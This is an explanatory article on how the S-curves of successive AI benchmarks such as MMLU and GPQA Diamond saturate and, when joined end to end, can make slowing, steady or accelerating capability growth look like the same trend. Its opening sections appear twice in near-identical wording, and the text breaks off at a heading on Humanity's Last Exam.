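# Why a chain of benchmark S-curves can look like steady AI progress

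## What is a benchmark S-curve?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks for language models work like exams, with hundreds or thousands of questions that have known answers, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. A benchmark's S-curve is the line traced by the best score over time, which usually starts low, climbs steeply for a while and then flattens near the maximum. Once it has flattened, developers turn to a harder exam and a new curve begins. Charts of AI progress often place these curves end to end, and the result can look like one smooth trend. Even if AI is progressing, whether the joined line shows the shape and speed of that progress depends on what a single curve measures.

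### Floor and ceiling

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, for several years the best-known exam of this kind. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so the test's floor is 25%, the score from random guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The three smaller models, with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. On easier benchmarks, the small models started well above chance and improved more steadily with size, so the differences between them were real. MMLU was too hard to measure those differences, and its scores alone make the three smaller models look equally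 capable and the improvement at the fourth look sudden.

The practical ceiling is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions. They estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contains errors, such as wrong answer keys, two correct options or missing context. A model that missed every faulty question and no others would score about 93.5%. The true ceiling is less exact, because a model can match a wrong key by luck or by having memorised it in training.

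Virology had the highest error rate, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. Ten leading models all scored between 55% and 60% on the virology sample. On the questions without errors, they scored between 86% and 93%. The ranking also changed, with one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moving from 16th place to joint first.

So a score near either end of the curve does little more than put a bound on a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives two examples. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is much better. Two strong reasoning models, o1 and o3, would both get very high scores on WinoGrande, an old common-sense test.

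### The logistic formula

Ho and colleagues model the whole curve with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, which has to be inferred from scores. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The discrimination, or slope, α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. It depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model goes from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of capability, so α is high. Mixing easy and very hard questions makes α lower. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

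When C equals D, the bracket is zero and the score is 50%, which defines difficulty on this scale. For a score of 90%, σ(x) = 0.9 gives x = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, so the model's capability must be 2.197/α above D. A model that scores 10% is the same distance below D. The range from 10% to 90%, where the test best distinguishes models, therefore spans about 4.4/α units of capability, which is 4.4 units if α is 1 and 2.2 if α is 2.

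Outside that stretch the score hardly changes. With α = 1, a one-unit rise in capability centred on D raises the score from 38% to 62%. A one-unit rise that starts four units above D raises it from 98.2% to 99.3%, which is about two more correct answers on a 200-question exam.

For a test with a floor f and a ceiling c, the natural extension is score = f + (c − f)σ(α(C − D)). When C = D, the score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, which is 62.5% for a four-option exam without faulty questions.

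Ho and colleagues assumed a logistic shape because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability except where a test is too hard or too easy, and because real scores tend to follow such a curve. The equation has no time variable, so scores form an S-curve over time only if the capability of the frontier (the best models available at a given date) keeps rising without long pauses or large jumps.

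### GPQA Diamond from start to saturation

Scores on GPQA Diamond traced a whole S-curve in under three years. The benchmark consists of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and MLCommons' *GPQA Diamond* page dates it to 20 November 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it includes only questions that two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access. GPT-4, which was already available, scored 39%. The later scores below come from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and both companies run such tests themselves. The release dates of o1 and o3 are from Epoch AI.

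| Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% | Vals AI |
| December 2024 | o1 | 73.2% | Vals AI |
| April 2025 | o3 | 84.1% | Vals AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| By October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

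The testers did not all use the same prompts, so differences of a point or two between sources are not meaningful, but the shape of the curve is still clear. The best score in the table rose by 11 points in the first six months, by 23 in the next seven, and by less than one between February and October 2026. About seven questions remain unsolved, and the score alone does not show whether they are hard or faulty.

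By September 2026 Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because the top scores were too close together. In its final table, first place and 21st place are less than four points apart, a gap that chance alone could produce on 198 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 is tied with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which costs less than a tenth as much. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with unusual staying power but still calls it "clearly saturated".

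### How common saturation is

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says benchmarks "are born impossible and die saturated". How many are saturated at any moment depends on the definition of saturation, and the two main counts use quite different definitions.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-only benchmarks for language models and recorded 14 design properties of each. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not approaching that level, they call this stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. Akhtar and Reuel's slides for the paper (2026) give the puzzle test ARC-AGI V1 as an example.

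Akhtar and colleagues base their saturation index on the gap between the best score and the fifth-best. They divide this gap by its standard error, the amount by which two such scores would typically differ through chance alone, and call the result R. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. They rate saturation as high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

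By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. That count depends on how the index treats test size. Tests in the sample range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and to keep the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For Vals AI's GPQA Diamond scores, this treats 198 questions as 14 and gives an index of 0.97. Using all 198 would give 0.64, which counts as moderate. When they tested the effect of using full test sizes, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band. Larger effective sizes can only lower the index, so 29 of 60 is on the high side of what the method could have produced. The index also treats the best score so far as the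 ceiling, so by itself it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

Akhtar and colleagues then asked what makes a benchmark saturate. They announce five hypotheses and list six, most of which fared badly:

1. *Public tests saturate faster than private ones.* They found no meaningful difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is a weak test.
2. *English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones.* They do in the raw figures, but the multilingual tests were on average 16 months younger, which accounts for most of the gap.
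3. *Tests written by people hold out longer than synthetic ones.* Expert-made tests were less saturated than others of similar age. Fully synthetic tests also had low saturation, but they are too recent to judge.
4. *Multiple choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended answers.* There was no meaningful difference between 28 closed and 31 open tests.
5. *Older and more popular tests saturate faster.* Popularity dropped out once they allowed for age. The share of saturated tests was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those older than five, a trend that is not statistically significant on its own.
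6. *Tests generated from templates saturate faster.* The difference was not significant.

In a joint analysis of all the properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built in, because that number affects the index through the standard error. I think the 43% matters more to anyone planning to track progress with one test, because it means that a large minority of benchmarks had stopped separating the best models before they were two years old.

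## What is a benchmark S-curve?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks for language models are exams with hundreds or thousands of questions, scored by the percentage a model answers correctly. Plotted over time, the best score on such an exam usually starts low, climbs steeply and then flattens near the maximum. This is the benchmark's S-curve. Once it has flattened, developers turn to a harder exam and a new curve begins. Charts of AI progress often place these curves end to end, and the result can look like one smooth trend. Even if AI is progressing, whether the joined line shows the shape and speed of that progress depends on what a single curve records.

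### Floor and ceiling

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, for several years one of the best-known exams of this kind. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%, the test's floor. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The three smaller ones, with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. On easier benchmarks, the small models started well above chance and improved more steadily with size, so they did differ in ability, but MMLU was too hard to show it. MMLU scores alone therefore make the three smaller models look equally ignorant and the improvement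 at the fourth look sudden.

At the top of the curve, the practical ceiling is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contains errors, such as wrong answer keys, two correct options or missing context. A model that missed every faulty question and no others would score about 93.5%. This ceiling is not exact, because a model can match a wrong key by luck or because it memorised the key in training.

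Virology had the highest error rate, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. Ten leading models all scored between 55% and 60% on the virology sample. On the questions without errors, they scored between 86% and 93% and their ranking changed. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first.

So a score near 0% or 100% gives little more than a bound on a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, gives two examples. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is much better. Two strong reasoning models, o1 and o3, would probably both ace WinoGrande, an old common-sense test.

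### The logistic formula

Ho and colleagues model the whole curve with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from scores. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The slope α, also called the discrimination, sets how steeply the score rises with capability. It reflects how widely the individual questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model goes from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small increase in capability, so α is high. A test that mixes easy and very hard questions has a low α. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

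When C equals D, the bracket is zero and the score is 50%, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%. A score of 90% requires σ(x) = 0.9, which gives x = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, so the model's capability must be 2.197/α above D. A model that scores 10% is the same distance below D. The range from 10% to 90%, where the score is most sensitive to capability, is therefore about 4.4/α wide, which is 4.4 units of capability if α is 1 and 2.2 if α is 2.

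Outside that stretch, the score hardly changes. When α = 1, a one-unit rise in capability centred on D raises the score from 38% to 62%. A one-unit rise that starts four units above D raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%, or about two more questions on a 200-question exam.

For a test with a floor f and a ceiling c, the natural extension is score = f + (c − f)σ(α(C − D)). When C = D, the score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, which is 62.5% for a four-option exam without faulty questions.

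The logistic shape is an assumption. Ho and colleagues chose it because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability except where a test is too hard or too easy, and because real scores tend to follow such a curve. The equation does not include time, so scores form an S-curve over time only if the capability of the frontier (the best models available at a given date) keeps rising without long pauses or large jumps.

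### GPQA Diamond from start to saturation

Scores on GPQA Diamond followed the whole S-curve in under three years. The benchmark has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and MLCommons' *GPQA Diamond* page dates it to 20 November 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its makers kept only questions that two experts had answered correctly and most skilled non-experts had got wrong, even with web access. GPT-4, already on the market by then, scored 39%, which is the first score in the table below. The next five scores are from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page and the last is from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. Both companies run such tests themselves. The release dates of o1 and o3 are from Epoch AI.

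| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 73.2% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 84.1% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% |
| By October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

The testers may not have used the same prompts, so a difference of a point or two between sources means little, but the shape of the curve is still clear. The score rose by 11 points in the first six months and by 23 in the next seven. Between February and October 2026 it rose by less than one point. About seven questions remain unsolved, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether they are hard or faulty.

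Vals AI last updated its table on 1 September 2026 and no longer runs the test on new models. First place and 21st place are less than four points apart, a gap that chance alone could produce on 198 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 is tied with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which costs less than a tenth as much. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with remarkable staying power but still calls it "clearly saturated".

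### How common saturation is

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that benchmarks "are born impossible and die saturated". The number of saturated benchmarks at any moment depends on the definition of saturation, and two recent counts use quite different definitions.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks for language models and 14 properties that might affect saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest level the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching that level, they call this stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. Akhtar and Reuel's example, in their slides for the paper, is the puzzle test ARC-AGI V1.

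Akhtar and colleagues base their saturation index on the gap between the best score and the fifth-best. They divide this gap by its standard error, which is roughly how much two such scores would differ by chance alone, and call the result R. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. They rate saturation as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

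By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. That count depends on how the index treats test size. Tests in the sample range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and to keep the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Applied to Vals AI's scores for GPQA Diamond, this treats 198 questions as 14 and gives an index of 0.97. Using all 198 would give 0.64, which counts as moderate. When they checked the effect of using full test sizes, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band. Full sizes can only lower the index, so using them would probably leave fewer than 29 benchmarks rated highly saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling,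 so it can't be used alone to distinguish saturation from stagnation.

Akhtar and colleagues then asked what makes a benchmark saturate. They announce five hypotheses and list six, most of which fared badly:

1. *Public tests saturate faster than private ones.* They found no meaningful difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is a weak test.
2. *English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones.* They do in the raw figures, but the multilingual tests were on average 16 months younger, which largely explains the gap.
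3. *Human-authored tests hold out longer than synthetic ones.* Expert-made tests were less saturated than others of similar age. Fully synthetic tests also had low saturation, but they are too recent to judge.
4. *Multiple choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended answers.* There was no meaningful difference between 28 closed and 31 open tests.
5. *Older and more popular tests saturate faster.* Popularity dropped out once they allowed for age. The share of saturated tests was 43% among those up to two years old and 55% among those older than five, a trend that is not statistically significant on its own.
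6. *Tests built from templates saturate faster.* The difference was not significant.

In a joint analysis of all the properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built in, because the index uses the standard error, which depends on that number. For anyone hoping to follow progress on a single test, the more important finding is that 43% of benchmarks had stopped separating the best models within two years of release.

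Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reached 80% on it. They applied this rule to 52 benchmarks that the three companies had used to evaluate their own models, and found that 27 were saturated. Of the 25 that were not, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Only two were older, and both tested video understanding.

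An 80% threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't show whether a benchmark has saturated. o3 passed 80% on GPQA Diamond in April 2025, and later models gained more than ten points. On MMLU's virology questions, faulty answer keys would have kept scores below 80% however good the models became. Deveci and Ataman also point out that companies tend to drop a benchmark once they do well on it, and that nobody usually knows how much of a high score comes from test questions that leaked into the training data. Still, these problems don't easily explain the age pattern, which fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb that benchmarks saturate within one to three years.

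### Rank, distance and the shape of a trend

Before a benchmark saturates, its scores can rank models, but it is harder to tell from them how far apart the models are. A percentage point does not represent a fixed gain in capability. Under the logistic formula, going from 50% to 60% takes about the same gain as going from 90% to 93%. One can convert scores back into capability, but the result depends on the assumed curve, especially near the ceiling.

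On GPQA Diamond, estimates of progress depend heavily on the assumed ceiling. Assume a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, and measure capability in units of 1/α. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is then 1.27 units, and the step from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.66, about half as large. Now suppose that about six of the 198 questions are faulty, so the ceiling is really 97%. The earlier step barely changes, to 1.32, but the later one nearly doubles, to 1.29. The two steps are then about equal, and progress no longer appears to have slowed between 2024 and 2026. The ranking of the four models is the same under both ceilings.

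A linear trend adds the same amount every year, and an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor every year. Telling which one capability follows requires a scale on which equal steps stand for equal steps in capability (statisticians call this an interval scale), and a percentage score does not meet that condition. Suppose capability rises by exactly one unit a year on a test with α = 1 and no guessing floor, starting four units below D. The yearly scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. For the first two years the score multiplies by about two and a half each year, which looks exponential. Around the middle it adds 23 points a year, which looks linear. By the end progress seems to have nearly stopped, although capability is still rising by one unit a year.

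## How can several S-curves look like one steady trend?

Joining several S-curves in one chart means choosing how high each new curve sits above the last. The simplest choice is to give every benchmark the same height. If new benchmarks also arrive at regular intervals, and the best models first score near the bottom of each one, the joined trend (the line the curves form end to end) is close to straight. It is just as straight whether capability growth is steady, slowing down or speeding up.

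Benchmarks often saturate one after another, which produces the series of S-curves in such a chart. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a study of benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, calls this pattern "consecutive saturation".

### Stacking tests of equal height

Suppose a benchmark enters use when the best model scores 10% on it and goes out of use when the best model scores 90%. Under the logistic formula, the best model's capability rises by 4.394/α units while the benchmark is in use, so the higher a test's discrimination α, the narrower the range of capability it covers.

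Suppose also that each benchmark lasts two years and that its successor replaces it immediately. Ho and colleagues say that most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years, so two years is at the slow end of the usual range.

If each new curve starts at the height where the last one ended, every test adds the same 80 points to the joined line, from 10% to 90%. With each test lasting two years, the line climbs 40 points a year, and this rate doesn't depend on C or α. If each test lasted one year, the line would climb 80 points a year, again regardless of how capability changed. The slope of the joined line is therefore 80 times the number of tests used up per year.

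The line still bends a little between the joints because each piece is an S-curve. If capability rises evenly during the two years, each piece stays within about 5 points of a straight line. A bend that small is hard to see on a chart of four tests that is 320 points tall.

A suitable series of tests exists for any capability path that keeps rising. Over a two-year period, the best model's score will rise from 10% to 90% if the test's difficulty D is halfway between the frontier's capability at the start and at the end, and α is 4.394 divided by the gain. The gain can be any size above zero; with no gain, no finite α would work. So under the logistic model, each completed test shows that capability rose, but not by how much.

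### Three worlds with the same scores

This example uses four benchmarks over eight years, with capability set to zero when the first one enters use. In the steady world, all four tests have a discrimination of α = 1. In the slowing world, discrimination doubles from each test to the next, and in the accelerating world it halves. The table gives each test's discrimination and the frontier's capability when the test goes out of use.

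| Years | Best score in every world | Steady | Slowing | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 10% to 90% | α = 1, C = 4.4 | α = 1, C = 4.4 | α = 1, C = 4.4 |
| 2–4 | 10% to 90% | α = 1, C = 8.8 | α = 2, C = 6.6 | α = 1/2, C = 13.2 |
| 4–6 | 10% to 90% | α = 1, C = 13.2 | α = 4, C = 7.7 | α = 1/4, C = 30.8 |
| 6–8 | 10% to 90% | α = 1, C = 17.6 | α = 8, C = 8.2 | α = 1/8, C = 65.9 |

The accelerating world ends with eight times the total gain of the slowing one. In the last two years, its capability rises 64 times as fast, by 17.6 units a year compared with 0.27.

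The scores at the start and end of each two-year period match across worlds by construction. If capability rises evenly within each period, the scores in between match too. α(C − D) then rises in a straight line from −2.197 to 2.197 in every period of every world, because a high α exactly offsets a small gain in C. At six-month intervals, the best score on the current test is 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and then the next test starts at 10%. Someone who saw only these scores could not tell which world had produced them.

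Assuming even progress within each period is a simplification, and without it the scores differ slightly between the worlds. Suppose the accelerating world speeds up smoothly, with its rate of progress doubling every two years, instead of changing speed at each handover. The six-monthly scores become 10%, 20%, 41%, 69% and 90%. In a world that slows smoothly, with its rate halving every two years, they are 10%, 31%, 59%, 80% and 90%. The scores halfway through each test's life differ by 18 points.

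In principle, that can tell the worlds apart, but only if every test follows the logistic curve exactly. A test with slightly more hard questions than easy ones could produce the same lag. Real progress is also uneven. On GraphWalks, a test of how well models keep track of long inputs, Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos reached 80%, while earlier scores were below 40%. One release like that can move the halfway score by more than the difference between the worlds.

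Stacking also works if each test follows a clipped line instead of a logistic curve. On a clipped line, the score rises in direct proportion to capability between 0% and 100% and is flat outside that range. Ho and colleagues found that this shape fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve. Each test then covers 0.8/α units of capability between scores of 10% and 90%, so the totals in the three worlds shrink but keep the same ratios, and the joined trend is perfectly straight.

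Comparisons between gains on different exams depend heavily on each exam's α. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that MMLU scores rose from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026. After adjusting for MMLU's guessing floor of 25% and its practical ceiling of about 93.5%, the first gain equals about 3.1 units divided by MMLU's α. The second equals about 1.7 units divided by the newer exam's α. If the two values of α are equal, the recent gain is about half the size of the earlier one. If the newer exam's α is a quarter of MMLU's, the recent gain is about twice the size of the earlier one. Lee writes that there is "no obvious way to compare scores across different benchmarks".

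Ho and colleagues likewise warn that a quick succession of saturated tests may be "somewhat misleading" to anyone watching for a sudden acceleration, because neither the slopes of ordinary benchmarks nor their relative difficulties are known in advance. Older models' scores on newer tests contain some of this missing information, which statistical indices are designed to extract.

### From a straight line to an exponential

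It seems odd to count a point on a very hard new exam the same as a point on an easy old one. Suppose instead that whoever draws the chart counts each successor as r times as high as the test before it. Give every test the same S-curve over time, with midpoints τ years apart, and let w set the width of the curve, so that a test takes 4.394w years to go from 10% to 90%. The total height at time t is

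S(t) = Σ rⁱ σ((t − iτ)/w)

where i numbers the tests and runs over all whole numbers, as if the chain had no beginning or end. Now move forward by τ years. Each curve then stands exactly where the curve before it stood, but with r times the weight:

S(t + τ) = Σ rⁱ σ((t − (i − 1)τ)/w) = r Σ rⁱ⁻¹ σ((t − (i − 1)τ)/w) = r·S(t)

The last step only renumbers the tests, which makes no difference to a sum over all of them. So the total multiplies by r every τ years. To see what kind of curve that is, let g = ln r/τ and define P(t) = S(t)e^(−gt). Over τ years S grows by a factor of r and e^(−gt) shrinks by the same factor, so P(t + τ) = P(t). Therefore

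S(t) = P(t)e^(gt)

which is an exponential with growth rate ln r/τ, multiplied by a ripple P that repeats every τ years.

The sum is meaningful only if it is finite. Tests from the distant past are saturated, so each contributes its full weight, and these weights shrink going back in time only if r is greater than 1. Tests in the distant future have scores near zero. Each step ahead multiplies the score by about e^(−τ/w) and the weight by r, so their product shrinks only if r is less than e^(τ/w). For two-year tests where each reaches 90% as the next reaches 10%, τ/w is 4.394 and e^(τ/w) is 81, so the sum is finite for any r between 1 and 81.

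The ripple is small when the curves are wide enough to run into one another. For logistic curves its size, as a fraction of the trend, is roughly

2 sin(πw ln r/τ) / sinh(2π²w/τ)

The denominator grows very quickly with w/τ. With the two-year tests above, the line deviates from a pure exponential by about 2% either way when r = 2, and by about 4.5% when r = 10. If each test instead goes from 10% to 90% in only about five months, while the midpoints stay two years apart, the line for r = 2 deviates by about 20% either way and looks like a staircase.

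A real chart starts with some first test, numbered 0. The relation then becomes

S(t + τ) = r·S(t) + σ((t + τ)/w)

The extra term comes from the first test and never exceeds 1. If r is greater than 1, that term soon becomes negligible and the total grows exponentially. If r = 1, the total rises by about 1 every τ years, which gives a straight line again. If r is less than 1, the total levels off towards 1/(1 − r). The same scores can therefore produce a straight line, an exponential or a plateau, depending only on how much weight each successor gets.

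The three weightings match the three worlds. Suppose the first test has weight 1, each later test has r times the weight of the one before it, and a finished test counts at full weight. After four tests, the total is 1.875 with r = 1/2, 4 with r = 1 and 15 with r = 2. Multiplying these totals by 4.394 gives 8.2, 17.6 and 65.9, the gains in the slowing, steady and accelerating worlds. A test's weight should be proportional to the capability it covers, which is 4.394/α, so the right r is the old test's α divided by the new one's. But the scores are identical in the three worlds, so they can't be used to choose r.

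With tests two years apart, r = 2 gives growth of 41% a year and r = 10 more than triples the total every year. With tests one year apart, r = 2 doubles it every year. The value of r is purely a decision about how to weight tests. The interval τ is partly a decision about tests as well. If the frontier gains v units of capability a year, and each test hands over to the next at 90%, then τ = 4.394/(αv). Test makers who halve α whenever v doubles will keep τ the same, and no acceleration appears on the chart. (The algebra would be identical if the S-curves belonged to successive technologies, but r and τ would then describe the technologies.)

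### What a straight line is evidence for

None of this is evidence that progress is uneven. If a straight joined trend is equally likely in all three worlds, seeing one should not change the odds between them. Someone with good independent reasons to think that capability is rising steadily can accept the whole derivation and still think so. It would be a mistake to count the chart as a further reason for that view or to treat the derivation as refuting it.

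A straight line is equally likely in all three worlds only if discrimination changes in two of them in exactly the way needed to keep the line straight. Suppose instead that every test has a discrimination of α = 1. In eight years, models in the steady world still use up four tests. In the accelerating world they use up 15, the last eight of them in two years. In the slowing world they don't finish the second test, on which the best score has reached 84%. The joined trend would then bend sharply upwards in the accelerating world and flatten in the slowing one, so a straight trend would be good evidence of steady progress.

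Real benchmarks presumably fall between these cases. If discrimination, α, varies by no more than a factor of k between tests, and all tests enter at 10%, leave at 90% and last equally long, then the average speed of progress also varies by no more than a factor of k between tests. In the example, α had to change by a factor of eight over four tests. Hiding a doubling of speed at every step through ten tests would require α to change by a factor of 512.

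There is also a limit to how high α can go. If every question has a logistic curve of the same steepness, the average over the whole test can be no steeper, even when all the questions are equally hard. Increasingly narrow tests can therefore mask a slowdown only until they reach this limit. After that, the tests have to last longer. I expect the stacking effect to mask moderate changes of pace fairly easily and very large ones only with difficulty, though the size of change it can mask depends on how much α really varies.

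### How well the other assumptions hold

Of the assumptions, regular replacement describes real benchmarks least well. If every test lasted exactly two years, each would become saturated at that age. But Akhtar and colleagues found many benchmarks saturated before the age of two and many others still unsaturated after five years. Several expert-made tests in their sample, including BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated after long use. Their figures show which benchmarks were saturated at one point in time, not how long each one lasted, but they don't seem to fit a regular two-year cycle.

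Uneven test lifetimes bend the straight line less than one might expect. Suppose that lifetimes average two years with a standard deviation of one year, and that each is independent of the others. Sixteen tests in a row then take about 32 years, with a standard deviation of four years. The chart has kinks from test to test, but they largely cancel over a long chain. The overall trend bends when the average lifetime gets longer or shorter over time. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* also describes benchmarks on which scores stagnate and then rise in a burst, and one of these can determine most of the shape of a chain with only three or four tests.

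Entry at the frontier means that the best models get the same low score on each new test when it launches. In practice, starting scores have varied. After a correction for guessing, the best models started at about 28% on MMLU, 19% on GPQA Diamond and 13% on Humanity's Last Exam. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* now recommends a lower launch score, between 0.1% and 10%.

The amount of capability a test covers depends heavily on that range. From 10% to 90% a test covers 4.4/α units, but from 0.1% to 90% it covers 9.1/α. More than half of that longer stretch lies below 10%, where the score hardly moves. Ofir Press, one of the creators of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, suggests going further, with questions so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times better. A chart of such tests in sequence would have long flat stretches between one test's rise and the next,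 unless it omitted the very low scores.

Gaps between tests have the opposite effect. If the best score on the old test reaches 90% a year before the next test arrives, neither test measures the frontier's progress during that year. If the new test's difficulty is matched to the models available at its release, the best score on it still starts at 10%, however much the models improved during the gap. A chart that joins the two curves directly then leaves out that year of progress. The gap is at least visible as a pause if the chart has dates along the bottom.

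The logistic model also implies that scores rise only when capability does, but the way developers choose questions can raise scores on its own. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by shash42, describes a developer who runs a frontier model on a pool of questions and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong. The model scores 0% on the finished benchmark. If models' mistakes were independent, an equally capable new model would be expected to score 70%. The real effect must be smaller because models tend to fail on the same questions, but shash42 argues that even a little randomness makes scores grow faster than capability. Each new benchmark in a chain built this way would therefore raise the joined trend somewhat, even if models had not improved.

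Finally, the three worlds put every test on a single scale of capability, so a lower score on a new test means that it is a harder test of the same thing. Real successors often test something else. Epoch AI suggests that replacements for the classic reasoning exams drop one of their usual features, for example by adding images or setting much longer tasks. At a staff retreat, its researchers laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the instructions each part was first used. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which people seem able to do in well under half an hour. The same generation of models scores much higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A stacked chart could therefore show the furniture test as the next level after GPQA Diamond, although the low score may reflect weak spatial reasoning more than greater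 difficulty.

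## How do benchmark designers shape the trend?

People who build a benchmark usually know roughly how current models would score on it, and they choose the questions, the spread of difficulty and the scoring rule with that in mind. AI companies later decide whether to report their results and when to stop reporting them. These choices determine where the benchmark's S-curve starts, how much capability it covers and when it ends. Economists would call the benchmark's difficulty endogenous, because it depends on the same models whose progress the benchmark measures.

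The practice is older than today's chatbots. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks from 2018, stopped separating the best systems within about a year. For its successor, SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues (2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose the others from an open call, favouring tasks that existing systems did badly on. They called the new benchmark "stickier" in their title. The best systems passed the human level on SuperGLUE within 18 months (Esposito and Zhang, 2026, *The Benchmark Ceiling*), and it no longer separates leading models.

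### Humanity's Last Exam

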